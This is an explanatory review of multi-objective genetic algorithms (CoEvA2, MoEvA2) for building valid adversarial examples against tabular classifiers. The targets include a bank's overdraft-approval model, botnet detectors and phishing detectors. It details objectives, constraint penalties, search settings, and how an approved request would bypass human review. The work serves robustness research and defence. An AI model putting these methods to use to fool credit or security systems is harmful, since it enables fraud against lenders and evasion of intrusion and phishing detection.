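# Multi-objective evolutionary search for valid adversarial examples on tabular data

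## What is a valid adversarial example on tabular data, and why look for one with a genetic algorithm?

Tabular data is laid out in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Each row, or record, describes something such as a loan application, a flow of network traffic or a web address, and each column, or feature, holds one of its properties. Banks, hospitals and security teams train machine-learning models to sort these records into classes, such as loans likely to be repaid or to default, and traffic that is harmless or malicious. An adversarial example is a record that someone has changed slightly so that the model puts it in the wrong class. On tabular data, the changed record also has to be possible. A loan whose monthly instalment doesn't fit its amount and interest rate is of little use to an attacker, because an ordinary validity check can reject it before the model scores it.

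Multi-objective evolutionary search is a way to find changed records that fool the model and still obey the rules of their domain. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) introduced its best-known form, MoEvA2 (MOEVA in later papers), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. It is a genetic algorithm, a kind of trial-and-error search modelled loosely on natural selection. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which attacks large pre-trained models for tables, treats it as the state of the art among search-based attacks that obey domain rules.

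### Classifier, threshold and budget

The experiments concern binary classifiers. Such a model takes a record x, written as a vector of n numbers, and returns a score h(x), its estimated probability that the record belongs to class 1. By convention class 1 is the one the attacker wants to escape: bad loans, phishing addresses, or traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). A threshold t turns the score into a decision:

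H(x) = 1 if h(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

If a bank sets t at 0.5, it refuses an applicant with a score of 0.55, and an attacker needs to change the application just enough to bring the score below 0.5.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original, for instance under some distance measure, but change the prediction to one the attacker chooses. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance allowed between the original and the changed record. The work on MoEvA2 mostly uses the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, on features scaled to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can move one feature by up to a fifth of its range, or four features by up to a tenth each.

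Budgets differ between papers, which matters when comparing their results. Simonetto and colleagues allowed 0.2 on loans and 4.0 on botnet traffic, where the largest possible distances are about 6.9 and 27.5. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses a budget of 0.5 on every dataset.

### Why a small change can make a record impossible

Slightly changing the brightness of every pixel in a photograph still leaves a photograph, usually of the same thing. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, that this works because pixels are continuous values in a fixed range. Limiting the distance between the original and the altered version therefore keeps an image plausible and usually preserves its meaning, but it guarantees neither for a row in a table.

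Take a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The standard repayment formula fixes the monthly instalment:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^T / ((1 + r)^T − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. That gives $332.14. Now suppose an attack lowers the amount to $9,800 and leaves the rest alone. The change is tiny by any distance measure, but the instalment should now be $325.50, and no lender's system would produce the record as it stands. An equality like this confines possible records to a thin surface inside the space of all records, and almost every small step in a random direction leaves it.

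A change can obey the domain's rules and still alter the correct label. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single feature, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, but the applicant is then a worse risk, and a model that refuses the loan is right. Researchers disagree about whether this should count against an attack. Kireev and colleagues, whose argument the review reports, hold that the threat is real whenever the attacker gets what they want with a feasible record, even if the correct label has changed. That seems persuasive for fraud, where the attacker cares about the money and not the label.

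Running an image-style attack and discarding the impossible results may leave very few examples. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried this on loan data and were left with an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the prediction. When they built the rules and the attacker's limits into the same attack, the average was 2,832.3.

### Four kinds of domain constraint

Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules into immutability, bounds, types and relations between features.

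Immutability rules specify which features the attacker cannot change. A borrower can influence the stated income, the purpose of the loan or the amount requested, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. In the Lending Club loan data, which many of these papers use, 19 features are under the lender's control and count as immutable. In the botnet data, 324 of the 756 features are immutable. How much this restricts an attacker depends on which features the model relies on. On a dataset of online card payments, Zeng and colleagues counted an average of 93.7 successful records with valid categories. The average fell to 4.3 when they froze the features that a fraudster could not plausibly change.

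Bounds set the lowest and highest values a feature can take. For loans, the MoEvA2 experiments use each feature's minimum and maximum in the data as its bounds, so an applicant's income cannot be negative or exceed the highest income recorded.

A feature's type can be continuous, whole-number or categorical. A count of open accounts cannot be 7.3, and a Lending Club loan runs for either 36 or 60 months. Categories are especially difficult because models usually receive them in one-hot form, with one column per category, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. An attack that treats those columns as ordinary numbers can produce a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, penalise values other than 0 or 1, more than one active category, and no active category.

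One-hot encoding also limits which features an attack can change within its distance budget. Switching from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The MoEvA2 paper apparently measures distance over the encoded columns, since it gives √47 as the largest possible distance on its 47-column loan data. If so, a budget of 0.2 rules out any switch of category, and the attack has to rely on numerical features.

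Relations tie features to one another, as the instalment formula does. Others are simpler: a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts, the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. The rules for network traffic include a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes for certain ports and a ban on the attacker reducing the number of connections. That last rule compares the changed record with the original, so the small formal language in which Simonetto and colleagues write constraints can refer to both original and current values. The language otherwise has arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or", which is enough for all the datasets below. MoEvA2 translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds.

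Many published attacks enforce only some of these rules. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 33 considered immutability, 38 considered bounds or types (which the review groups together) and 28 considered relations. Only 13 covered all three groups. More recently, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lets the attacker change every retained feature, but recommends that future evaluations enforce all four kinds of rule.

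In these papers, an adversarial example is valid if it satisfies a written list of rules. If the rules are correct, every record of a real loan or network flow satisfies them. But the list can be incomplete, so a vector that satisfies every rule may still not correspond to anything that anyone could submit.

### Three conditions, one record

For an original record x₀ that the model places in class 1, a changed record x is a valid adversarial example if

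- the model no longer places it in class 1: h(x) < t;
- it stays within the budget: L2(x − x₀) ≤ ε;
- it satisfies every domain constraint, so its total penalty is 0.

The same record has to meet all three conditions. An attack fails if one candidate fools the model and only a different one obeys the rules. Simonetto and colleagues published a gradient attack, C-PGD, alongside MoEvA2. Against a neural network trained on loan data, C-PGD found records that obeyed the rules within the budget in 61.68% of cases and records that fooled the model in 22.03%. It found a record that did both in 9.85% of cases.

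Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. The unchanged original uses none of the budget and breaks no rules, but it fails on the score. Every change that lowers the score uses some of the budget and may break a rule.

### Genetic algorithms

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's output fastest. This requires access to the model's internals and an output that varies smoothly. Random forests and other tree ensembles, which are very common on tabular data, have no useful gradient because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off, then jumps. Many domain rules, such as "if this count is above zero, that one must be too", have the same problem.

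A genetic algorithm needs no slope. It keeps a population of candidate records and improves it over many rounds, called generations. In each generation it

1. picks parents from the population and combines the feature values of one with those of another (crossover);
2. makes small random changes to the resulting children (mutation);
3. scores the candidates and keeps the better ones for the next generation (selection).

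To do this, the algorithm only has to know how good each candidate is. It calculates the distance and the rule violations from the record itself with simple arithmetic. It needs only the score h(x) from the model, so the same search runs unchanged on a neural network, a random forest or any other classifier that returns probabilities.

The score has to be graded. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a mutation lowers a record's score from 0.90 to 0.60. A search that uses the scores keeps that candidate and builds on it. If the system returned only "accept" or "refuse", the search could not tell the candidate apart from one whose score had not changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues call attacks that use these scores "score-based" and attacks that use only class labels "decision-based". MoEvA2 is score-based.

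Before MoEvA2, Xu and colleagues (2016) used genetic search to alter malicious PDF files until detectors classified them as benign, but they needed a separate checker to test whether the altered files still worked. MoEvA2 instead evaluates the rules directly on the feature vector and minimises their violation along with the classifier's score and the distance from the original input. It ranks candidates without combining the three into one number, so nobody has to choose weights for them in advance.

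### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may have query access, which lets them submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or might know how the system turns raw objects into features. NIST singles out this last assumption as important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

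The original MoEvA2 paper calls the attack grey-box, but its threat model gives the attacker the model and its parameters, the feature set and the constraints, which amounts to white-box access. A later review, which shares four authors with that paper, lists MoEvA2 under black-box attacks with queries. These descriptions are compatible if we separate the access the paper assumes from the access the algorithm uses. The search never uses the parameters, but it needs probabilities for thousands of candidates, a way to submit feature vectors it has constructed, and a written list of the domain's rules. An attacker with only those things is best described as grey-box.

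### Success rate and robust accuracy

The MoEvA2 paper reports success rate, the share of attacked records for which the attack finds at least one valid adversarial example. The 2024 papers report robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models, replaces any attempt that breaks a rule with the original record and counts that record as correctly classified.

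The two measures add up to 100% only if the model classified every attacked record correctly before the attack. In the 2024 papers, the attacks skip records that the model already misclassifies, but those records still count in the total. If accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, the attack has succeeded on two thirds of the records it could have flipped, not the 70% that a robust accuracy of 30% might suggest.

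Both measures cover only one critical class: rejected loans, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware, or patients who do not survive. The other class is left out because nobody disguises a good application as a bad one. "Accuracy" here is therefore the share of bad cases the model catches, and it ignores false alarms. In the results of *TabularBench*, one network trained to resist attacks catches 99.4% of phishing addresses but classifies only 70.0% of all addresses correctly, because it flags so many harmless ones. Another, trained on loans, classifies 79.9% of them correctly but never flags a bad loan, so its accuracy on the critical class is zero even before an attack.

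### The datasets

Five datasets recur throughout the work on MoEvA2.

| Dataset | Task | Class under attack | Records | Features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Credit scoring | Rejected loans | 1,220,092 | 47 or 28 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) |
| CTU-13 | Botnet detection | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| URL | Phishing detection | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) |
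| Malware | Malware detection | Malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 (4 linear, 3 non-linear) |
| WiDS | Survival in intensive care | Patients who do not survive | 91,713 | 186 | 30 (all linear) |

The two figures for LCLD seem to describe the same data. The MoEvA2 paper counts 47 inputs after one-hot encoding. The 2024 papers list 28 features in their tables and 47 inputs in their appendices, so the 28 probably counts each categorical feature once. *TabularBench* gives 9 relations for LCLD and 31 for WiDS in its main table, but 10 and 30 in its appendix.

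"Rejected" is an imprecise word for the loans, because Lending Club had accepted every loan in the data. Class 1 consists of the loans it later charged off, meaning it gave up on collecting them. The model predicts default, and the papers treat that prediction as a refusal.

The number of relations is a poor guide to difficulty. Malware has only seven, but each involves most of its 24,222 features. CTU-13 is hard because an example must satisfy 360 relations at once. Less than 1% of CTU-13's records are botnet traffic, so Simonetto and colleagues base their success rates for it on 389 records, compared with 4,000 for the loans.

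## How did the first genetic attack on a bank's credit model work?

MoEvA2 grew out of an attack on a single bank's model. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built a machine-learning system to approve overdrafts and wanted to know whether someone could trick it. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tried three existing attacks on the system in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). None produced a usable record, so they built a genetic algorithm called CoEvA2 (Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack).

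### The bank's model

When a payment would take an account below zero, the bank's payment system uses the model to decide whether to allow it. If the model approves the request, the payment goes through. If the model rejects it, an employee reviews the request and can overrule the rejection. An attacker who gets the model to approve a request therefore also avoids human review.

The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees, each at most eight levels deep. It correctly classified 80% of the test requests and 99% of the requests it was trained on.

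Each request is a vector of 46 features, of which the attack could change 16. *Multi-objective Robust Machine Learning For Critical Systems With Scarce Data* (Ghamizi, 2022), a doctoral thesis that retells the study, explains that the bank recalculates some features once a day and others after every transaction. According to the thesis, the attack could change the transaction features that update in real time, plus a group of categorical and numerical features that a new transaction affects.

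The real features are confidential, so the published examples are stand-ins of similar complexity. In one example, a customer's debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. Another is a risk grade from 1 to 10, which the bank assigns and the customer cannot change. A changed record must also still describe an overdraft, meaning a payment larger than the account balance. The researchers considered an overdraft worthwhile for an attacker only if it exceeded 1,000 currency units.

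### Why existing attacks produced nothing usable

One of the three existing attacks was designed for decision trees. It changes features until a tree's decision flips, and Ghamizi and colleagues applied it to one tree after another until the forest's prediction changed. The other two, PGD and CW2, are gradient attacks from image recognition. Since a forest has no useful gradient, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it, attacked the network, and tried the resulting records on the forest.

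The tree attack fooled the forest on 74.86% of inputs, PGD on 17.30% and CW2 on 80.00%, but none of the resulting records satisfied the domain constraints. PGD moved records by an average distance of only 0.10, about a hundredth of the distance for the tree attack, so small changes alone did not keep them valid.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because these attacks didn't take the rules into account. In a second, more informative test, the researchers adapted the tree attack to leave immutable features alone, check bounds at every change and update any features that depended on the one it had just altered. On 4,000 refused requests, it found records that obeyed the rules in 0.20% of cases and records that fooled the model in 25.85%, but no record that did both.

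They also tried an attack that converts the trees into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which can also take the domain's rules as constraints. In principle, this solves the problem exactly. But on a public credit dataset with half as many features and much simpler rules, the attack had found no valid adversarial example after 20 hours.

Ghamizi concludes that the bank's rules and feature engineering protected it against attackers with reasonable resources, but only while the rules stayed secret. CoEvA2 assumes that the attacker has these rules.

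### Four objectives in one number

CoEvA2 minimises four quantities:

- f₁ = h(x), the model's probability for class 1, here the class of requests to refuse;
- f₂ = L2(x − x₀), the distance from the original request;
- f₃ = 1 / amount, which falls as the requested overdraft grows;
- f₄ = the mean penalty over all the numerical constraints.

CoEvA2 calculates a penalty for each constraint by rewriting it as an expression that must be at least zero. In the public version of the code, which uses Lending Club loans in place of the bank's data, one rule is that a borrower cannot have more bankruptcies than derogatory public records (a category that includes bankruptcies). The expression for this rule is derogatory records minus bankruptcies. For a borrower with one derogatory record and three bankruptcies, it equals −2, so the penalty is 2 before scaling.

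The attack then adds the four quantities into a single fitness value, where lower is better:

fitness(x) = 2f₁ + f₂ + 100f₃ + 1,000f₄.

The researchers chose the weights based on the bank's requirements and experience. Rule violations got the largest weight because an impossible record is useless. The loan amount got the second largest because it is what the bank could lose. Distance got the smallest because the researchers wanted it only to rank records that already worked.

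A sum like this can still rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the model refuses any request with a score of 0.4 or more, and take three candidates that ask for the same amount, so that the amount term makes no difference between them:

| Candidate | h(x) | Distance | Mean penalty | Fitness without the amount term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged original | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fools the model, breaks a rule slightly | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 1.4 |
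| Fools the model, obeys every rule | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

The third is the only successful attack, and it has the worst fitness. With these weights, lowering the score by 0.3 offsets a distance of at most 0.6.

The weights are also hard to interpret without the scale of each objective. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the amount objective as normalised but do not give the scale. If the amount were in currency units, raising a request from 1,000 to 100 million would improve the fitness by about 0.1, as much as lowering the model's score by 0.05. If it were scaled so that 100 million became 1, the same rise would improve the fitness by nearly 10 million, and the amount would far outweigh the other objectives.

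### From one refused request to a population of candidates

For each refused request, CoEvA2 creates 40 candidates by setting the 16 mutable features to random values. The values stay within each feature's bounds and allowed categories, but the candidates can violate the relations between features. The researchers allowed this because a search that discarded every invalid candidate would have few routes from one valid record to another. Penalizing invalid candidates instead lets the search pass through them and still measure whether it is getting closer to a valid record.

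The algorithm then repeats three steps for 10,000 generations:

1. **Tournament selection.** It compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the lower fitness, which removes half the population.
2. **Simulated binary crossover.** It picks pairs of survivors and creates two children from each pair, with feature values scattered around those of the parents. If the parents have 0.2 and 0.6 for some feature, the children might have 0.22 and 0.58, or 0.18 and 0.62. Children usually land close to one parent or the other, so parents that resemble each other produce children that resemble them both.
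3. **Polynomial mutation.** It gives each mutable feature of each child a 1 in 16 chance of a random change, so an average of one feature changes per child. Small changes are more likely than large ones, and whole-number features stay whole.

The survivors and their mutated children form the next generation, which again has 40 candidates. After the last generation, CoEvA2 returns the candidates that satisfy the constraints. Running it on 4,000 requests took about 24 days.

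### What each objective contributed

The bank's test data contained 19,274 requests that the model had correctly refused. Ghamizi and colleagues drew 4,000 of them at random and ran several versions of the search, once per request, leaving out different objectives. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each version found a suitable record.

| Objectives in the search | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Does both | Does both, for over 1,000 units |
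|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9 | 27.1 | 17.2 | 8.45 |
| All except distance | 0 | 31.18 | 0 | 0 |
| All except amount | 100 | 18.79 | 18.79 | 0 |
| Rule violations only | 0 | 57.15 | 0 | 0 |

With all four objectives, the attack succeeded on 8.45% of requests, or about one in twelve, so an attacker would not need many refused requests to find one that works. Retraining the forest on the attack's output stopped the same attack.

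The researchers also report more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples. That is about 39 for each request on which the attack succeeded, out of a population of 40. Nearly every member of the final population must have been a success, so the 13,000 are mostly variants of only about 340 attacks.

In successful runs, the population met the constraints after about 100 generations. Within 200 generations, the overdraft had reached 100 million currency units, the most the system would authorise. The average score settled around 0.35, slightly below the model's threshold.

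Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that all four objectives are crucial, which is true if the attacker insists on more than 1,000 units. Without the amount objective, every run ended with records that obeyed the rules, and 18.79% also fooled the model, but none reached that amount. They explain that the search then made only small changes to other features. The requests whose decisions it flipped were presumably already for small amounts.

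Dropping the amount objective does no harm, though, if the aim is only to find a valid record that the model misclassifies. The success rate was slightly higher without it, 18.79% against 17.2%. Including it also left 41.1% of runs with no record that obeyed the rules, even though rule violations had ten times the weight of the amount objective.

CoEvA2 has no perturbation budget, so a successful example did not have to stay within a fixed distance of the original. In successful runs the distance stayed around 0.9, but this can't be compared with the budgets of 0.2 or 0.5 in later papers. If all 46 features ran from 0 to 1, no two records could be more than √46, or about 6.8, apart. The search that minimised only rule violations kept every feature within its bounds and still produced distances above 1,000, so the study must have measured distance on some other scale.

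### Why staying close keeps a record valid

In the table, the two versions of the search without the distance objective both scored zero on validity, even though one of them was a search whose only objective was to satisfy the rules. The two versions with the distance objective scored 58.9% and 100%, although distance had the smallest weight of the four objectives.

The original request is real, so it satisfies every rule. CoEvA2 starts by scrambling the mutable features, which breaks many of the relations between them. Suppose a customer has monthly repayments of 600 and an income of 3,000, so the debt ratio is 0.20. A random candidate might have repayments of 900, an income of 1,500 and a debt ratio of 0.05, when the ratio should be 0.60. Changing any of the three numbers could repair this. But if income also appears in other rules, changing it to fix the ratio may break another rule, and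 the mean penalty may barely move. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step that reduces one violation increases another.

The distance objective always rewards moving the three values back towards 600, 3,000 and 0.20, which satisfy all the rules, so it guides the search towards a valid record. Ghamizi and colleagues similarly explain that limiting the distance keeps the search near the original, where valid records are easier to find.

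This hypothesis fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism. The random start may be part of the problem. A search that began with copies of the original would start from a valid record and might need the distance objective much less. It is also unclear how long the rules-only search ran. The researchers say it used the same settings as CoEvA2, which means 10,000 generations, but elsewhere they say 1,000. The difference probably matters little, since successful runs of the full attack met the constraints within about 100 generations.

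### Would a search without weights have done better?

Ghamizi and colleagues considered two alternatives to the expert's weights and included both in their public code. One searches automatically for better weights. The other uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that compares candidates on each objective separately instead of adding the objectives together. Ghamizi identifies this version as the original MoEvA2. The researchers report, without figures, that the alternatives gave only limited improvement over the expert's weights. They doubted that either could make a major difference when the constraints are so interdependent.

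On the one real system where the same group tried both approaches, a sensible set of weights did nearly as well as multi-objective search. This weakens the case that weighted sums are the main obstacle to finding valid adversarial examples. The limit may have been elsewhere, for instance in the 30 features that the attack could not change. However, "limited improvement" is vague, and from a starting point of 8.45%, even a few percentage points would be a large relative gain.

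The results above also show how a weighted sum can fail, since adding the amount objective left many runs with no valid record. An algorithm that kept the objectives separate could keep both a small, valid request and a large, invalid one and try to combine them. This could plausibly help, but the researchers' remark about NSGA-II suggests that it didn't help much here.

The practical case against weights is stronger. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that someone has to tune CoEvA2's weights by hand. Simonetto and colleagues argue that earlier attacks, including CoEvA2, would need drastic changes to work in another domain. "Drastic" seems a little strong, since three of the four objectives would carry over to any table. But someone would still have to replace the amount objective and choose new weights, because a bank's priorities don't help in choosing weights for a domain like botnet traffic.

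### Two other evolutionary attacks from 2020

CoEvA2 was one of several evolutionary attacks on tabular data to appear that year. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) used a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation to disguise malicious network traffic as normal. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves through the space of possible records, drawn towards both the best point it has found and the best point any candidate has found.

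Both searches maximised only the probability of "benign" according to four classifiers voting together. Neither had a distance objective, because the researchers reasoned that people do not easily notice large changes in network data. The searches handled constraints when building candidates. In NSL-KDD, the older of the two datasets, the attack could change 29 features but could only increase most of them, since an attacker can pad traffic with empty packets but cannot safely remove content. Binary features stayed binary, and certain pairs of rates had to sum to 1. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that this attack overlooks domain constraints, which is a fair description of its fitness function but ignores these rules. Still, the attack had no general way to express a relation such as the instalment formula.

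Alhajjar and colleagues tested the altered traffic on 11 classifiers, including the four that had guided the search. On the newer dataset, UNSW-NB15, the average share of malicious records that passed as normal rose from 5.00% to 73.71% with the genetic algorithm and 63.23% with the particle swarm. With no limit on distance and few relations to satisfy, random changes under the same constraints did about as well as the swarm, at 63.17%. On the bank's model, by contrast, even a guided search failed when it lacked the right objectives.

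*PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) instead aimed to explain and check credit models by finding what would have to change for a customer to get a different decision. Its genetic algorithm also used a weighted sum, which rewarded a change in the model's score and subtracted 0.6 for each altered feature and 0.2 times the L2 distance. The algorithm relaxed both weights when the search stalled.

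PermuteAttack replaces a feature's value with one that occurs in the training data, which keeps the value within bounds and of the right type. Users can protect features by excluding them from the search, but they have no language for writing rules. PermuteAttack handles relations between features statistically, by drawing new values from records that resemble the candidate in their other features. It repeats this a few times so that several altered features fit together.

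On a German dataset of 1,000 loans, the attack flipped all 400 test decisions by a small random forest, changing an average of 2.35 features. It faced no written rules and could alter even a customer's age, so this result does not show that it is stronger than CoEvA2. Hashemi and Fathi also trained a second model to tell the altered records from real ones. This model missed 12% of the altered records when the attack changed features independently and 49% when the attack used the statistical method, though a record that looks typical can still break an exact rule.

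## How does MoEvA2 turn one record into a valid adversarial example?

MoEvA2 replaces CoEvA2's weighted sum with three separate objectives, none of which is specific to banking. Applying it to a new domain only requires writing that domain's rules in the constraint language of Simonetto and colleagues. MoEvA2 runs a separate search for each record it attacks.

### The constraint language

A constraint compares numbers calculated from the record. Expressions (ψ) and constraints (ω) follow this grammar, in which vertical bars separate the alternatives:

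ψ := c | f | xᵢ | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂

ω := ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂

An expression can be a constant c, the current value of a feature f, the value xᵢ of feature i in the original record, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷. A constraint can compare two expressions (the symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >), require a feature to take one of a list of values, or join two constraints with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨).

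The language has no "if", so "if a, then b" is written as the equivalent "not a, or b". For example, the phishing rule that an address containing "http" must contain a slash becomes (http ≤ 0) ∨ (slashes > 0), where "http" and "slashes" are the number of times each appears in the address.

It has no power operator either, although the instalment formula contains (1 + r)^T. Since Lending Club loans run for either 36 or 60 months, one could write a separate formula for each term, spell out the power as repeated multiplication and join the two cases with "or". Adding a new operator is easier, and the documentation of TabularBench, whose code includes MoEvA2, explains how. It also describes a division operator that returns a fallback value when the denominator is zero. A search that changes features at random needs something like this, because it may well set income to zero when a rule divides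 by income.

### From formula to penalty

Each type of formula has its own penalty:

| Constraint | Penalty | Example | Penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) | Open accounts ≤ total accounts, with 12 open and 10 in total | 2 |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) | Minimum payment < maximum payment, with both at 50 | τ |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | abs(ψ₁ − ψ₂) | Debt ratio = repayments ÷ income, with 0.20 recorded and 0.25 calculated | 0.05 |
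| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | the smallest abs(f − ψᵢ) | Term is 36 or 60, with a term of 40 | 4 |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties | The account rule and the term rule above | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties | The account rule or the term rule above | 2 |

Constraints with ≥ and > become ≤ and < when the two sides are swapped. The paper's table has no entry for ≠, but "a ≠ b" means "a < b or a > b", which the other rows cover. The sum and the minimum work because penalties are never negative, so a sum is zero only when both parts are zero, and a minimum is zero when either part is.

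τ is a tiny positive number, 0.00001 in an example from Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 paper. It makes equality count as a violation of a strict inequality, but it can also hide violations. For example, if an address has one "http" and no slashes, the penalty for http ≤ 0 is 1 and the penalty for slashes > 0 is τ, so the rule as a whole has a penalty of 0.00001. Fixing the violation would barely lower the penalty, and a check that tolerates larger errors would accept the address. Because the number of slashes is always whole, writing slashes ≥ 1 instead raises the penalty to 1 and avoids the problem.

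### The three objectives

MoEvA2 minimises three functions of a candidate x, given the original record x₀:

| Objective | Formula | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the true class | g₁(x) = h(x) | g₁(x) < t |
| Size of the change | g₂(x) = L2(x − x₀) | g₂(x) ≤ ε |
| Violation of the rules | g₃(x) = sum of penalty(x, ω) over all constraints ω | g₃(x) = 0 |

Here h(x) is the score for class 1, the true class of every record under attack. The paper defines g₂ for any of the usual distance measures, but its experiments use L2 because the records mix binary, whole-number and continuous features.

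The published pseudocode takes neither the threshold t nor the budget ε as input. Simonetto and colleagues reason that lowering h(x) makes a misclassification more likely whatever the threshold is. Both t and ε are used only to check the results, so the same final population can be tested against several thresholds or budgets.

Extending the method to models with more than two classes requires changing only g₁. Such a model computes a score h_k(x) for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score.

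- In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, so g₁(x) = h_y(x), where y is the true class.
- In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular class ŷ, so g₁(x) = 1 − h_ŷ(x).

With more than two classes, no single threshold on g₁ separates success from failure, so an implementation has to compare the class scores directly. For example, in an untargeted attack on a three-class model, a true-class score of 0.40 means the attack fails if the other scores are 0.35 and 0.25, but succeeds if they are 0.45 and 0.15. The paper tests only binary classifiers, and according to TabularBench's *Attacks* documentation, the combined attack that includes MoEvA2 accepts only binary labels.

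### A worked example

Take again the $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month, with its instalment of $332.14. Suppose a candidate cuts the amount to $9,500 and leaves everything else alone. The formula now requires an instalment of $315.54. Before rounding, the penalty is

abs(332.143 − 315.536) = 16.607,

or 16.61 in dollars. Now add the rule that the term must be 36 or 60 months, with the penalty min(abs(T − 36), abs(T − 60)). The table shows what happens if the candidate makes further changes, keeping the amount at $9,500 throughout.

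| Further change | Instalment penalty | Term penalty | g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.61 | 0 | 16.61 |
| Instalment to $320 | 4.46 | 0 | 4.46 |
| Instalment to $315.54 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Interest rate to 1.30% a month | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Term to 34 months | 1.16 | 2 | 3.16 |
| Term to 48 months | 81.97 | 12 | 93.97 |
| Term to 60 months | 120.82 | 0 | 120.82 |
| Term to 60 months, instalment to $211.32 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

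The term penalty is the distance to the nearer permitted value, 36 or 60 months. It rises from 0 at 36 months to 12 at the midpoint, 48 months, and falls back to 0 at 60.

The candidate can satisfy both rules by restoring the original amount, lowering the instalment to $315.54, raising the interest rate to just over 1.30%, or switching to 60 months with an instalment of $211.32. These options are equally good on g₃ but differ on the other objectives. A higher interest rate would probably raise the risk the model predicts for the loan, since lenders charge risky borrowers more, and the applicant may not be able to change the rate.

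Switching to the longer term moves the record too far. If the term is a single feature scaled so that 36 months is 0 and 60 months is 1, the switch alone uses a distance of 1, and the limit in the original loan experiments is 0.2. Lowering the loan amount and the instalment uses much less. If amounts in the data span $40,000 and instalments span $1,700, the two cuts together use a distance of only about 0.016, which leaves almost the whole limit for changes to other features.

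Changing the term to 34 months reduces g₃ from 16.61 to 3.16 but breaks a second rule. Lowering the instalment to $330.98 then reduces g₃ to 2, which is the penalty for the invalid term. Restoring the term to 36 months would now raise g₃ to 15.44 unless the instalment changed too, so a search that followed one candidate and accepted only single-feature improvements would be stuck. A search that keeps a population may still have other candidates with 36-month terms to build on.

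### One run from start to finish

Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the algorithm line by line. In words, it does the following:

1. Fill a population with L copies of the original record.
2. Pick parents at random from the population.
3. Combine the parents' feature values to make C children.
4. Mutate the children and add them to the population.
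5. Calculate g₁, g₂ and g₃ for every member.
6. Keep L members and discard the rest.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of generations, then return the last population and its scores.

The 2024 experiments keep 200 members, create 100 children per generation and run for 100 generations. The public code defaults to the same settings, except that it keeps 203 members.

MoEvA2 starts with copies of the original record, whereas CoEvA2 starts with a random population. Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that copies worked better, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the original already satisfying the constraints. A copy starts with g₂ and g₃ both at zero and needs only a lower score. But the initial population has no variety, and combining two identical parents gives two more copies, so every difference in the first generation comes from mutation.

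The sources differ on how the algorithm chooses parents. The main text of the 2022 paper describes a tournament that favours candidates which dominate others, but the paper's pseudocode and appendix, as well as the thesis, describe a random choice. An implementer can reasonably choose parents at random and have candidates compete only in the survival step.

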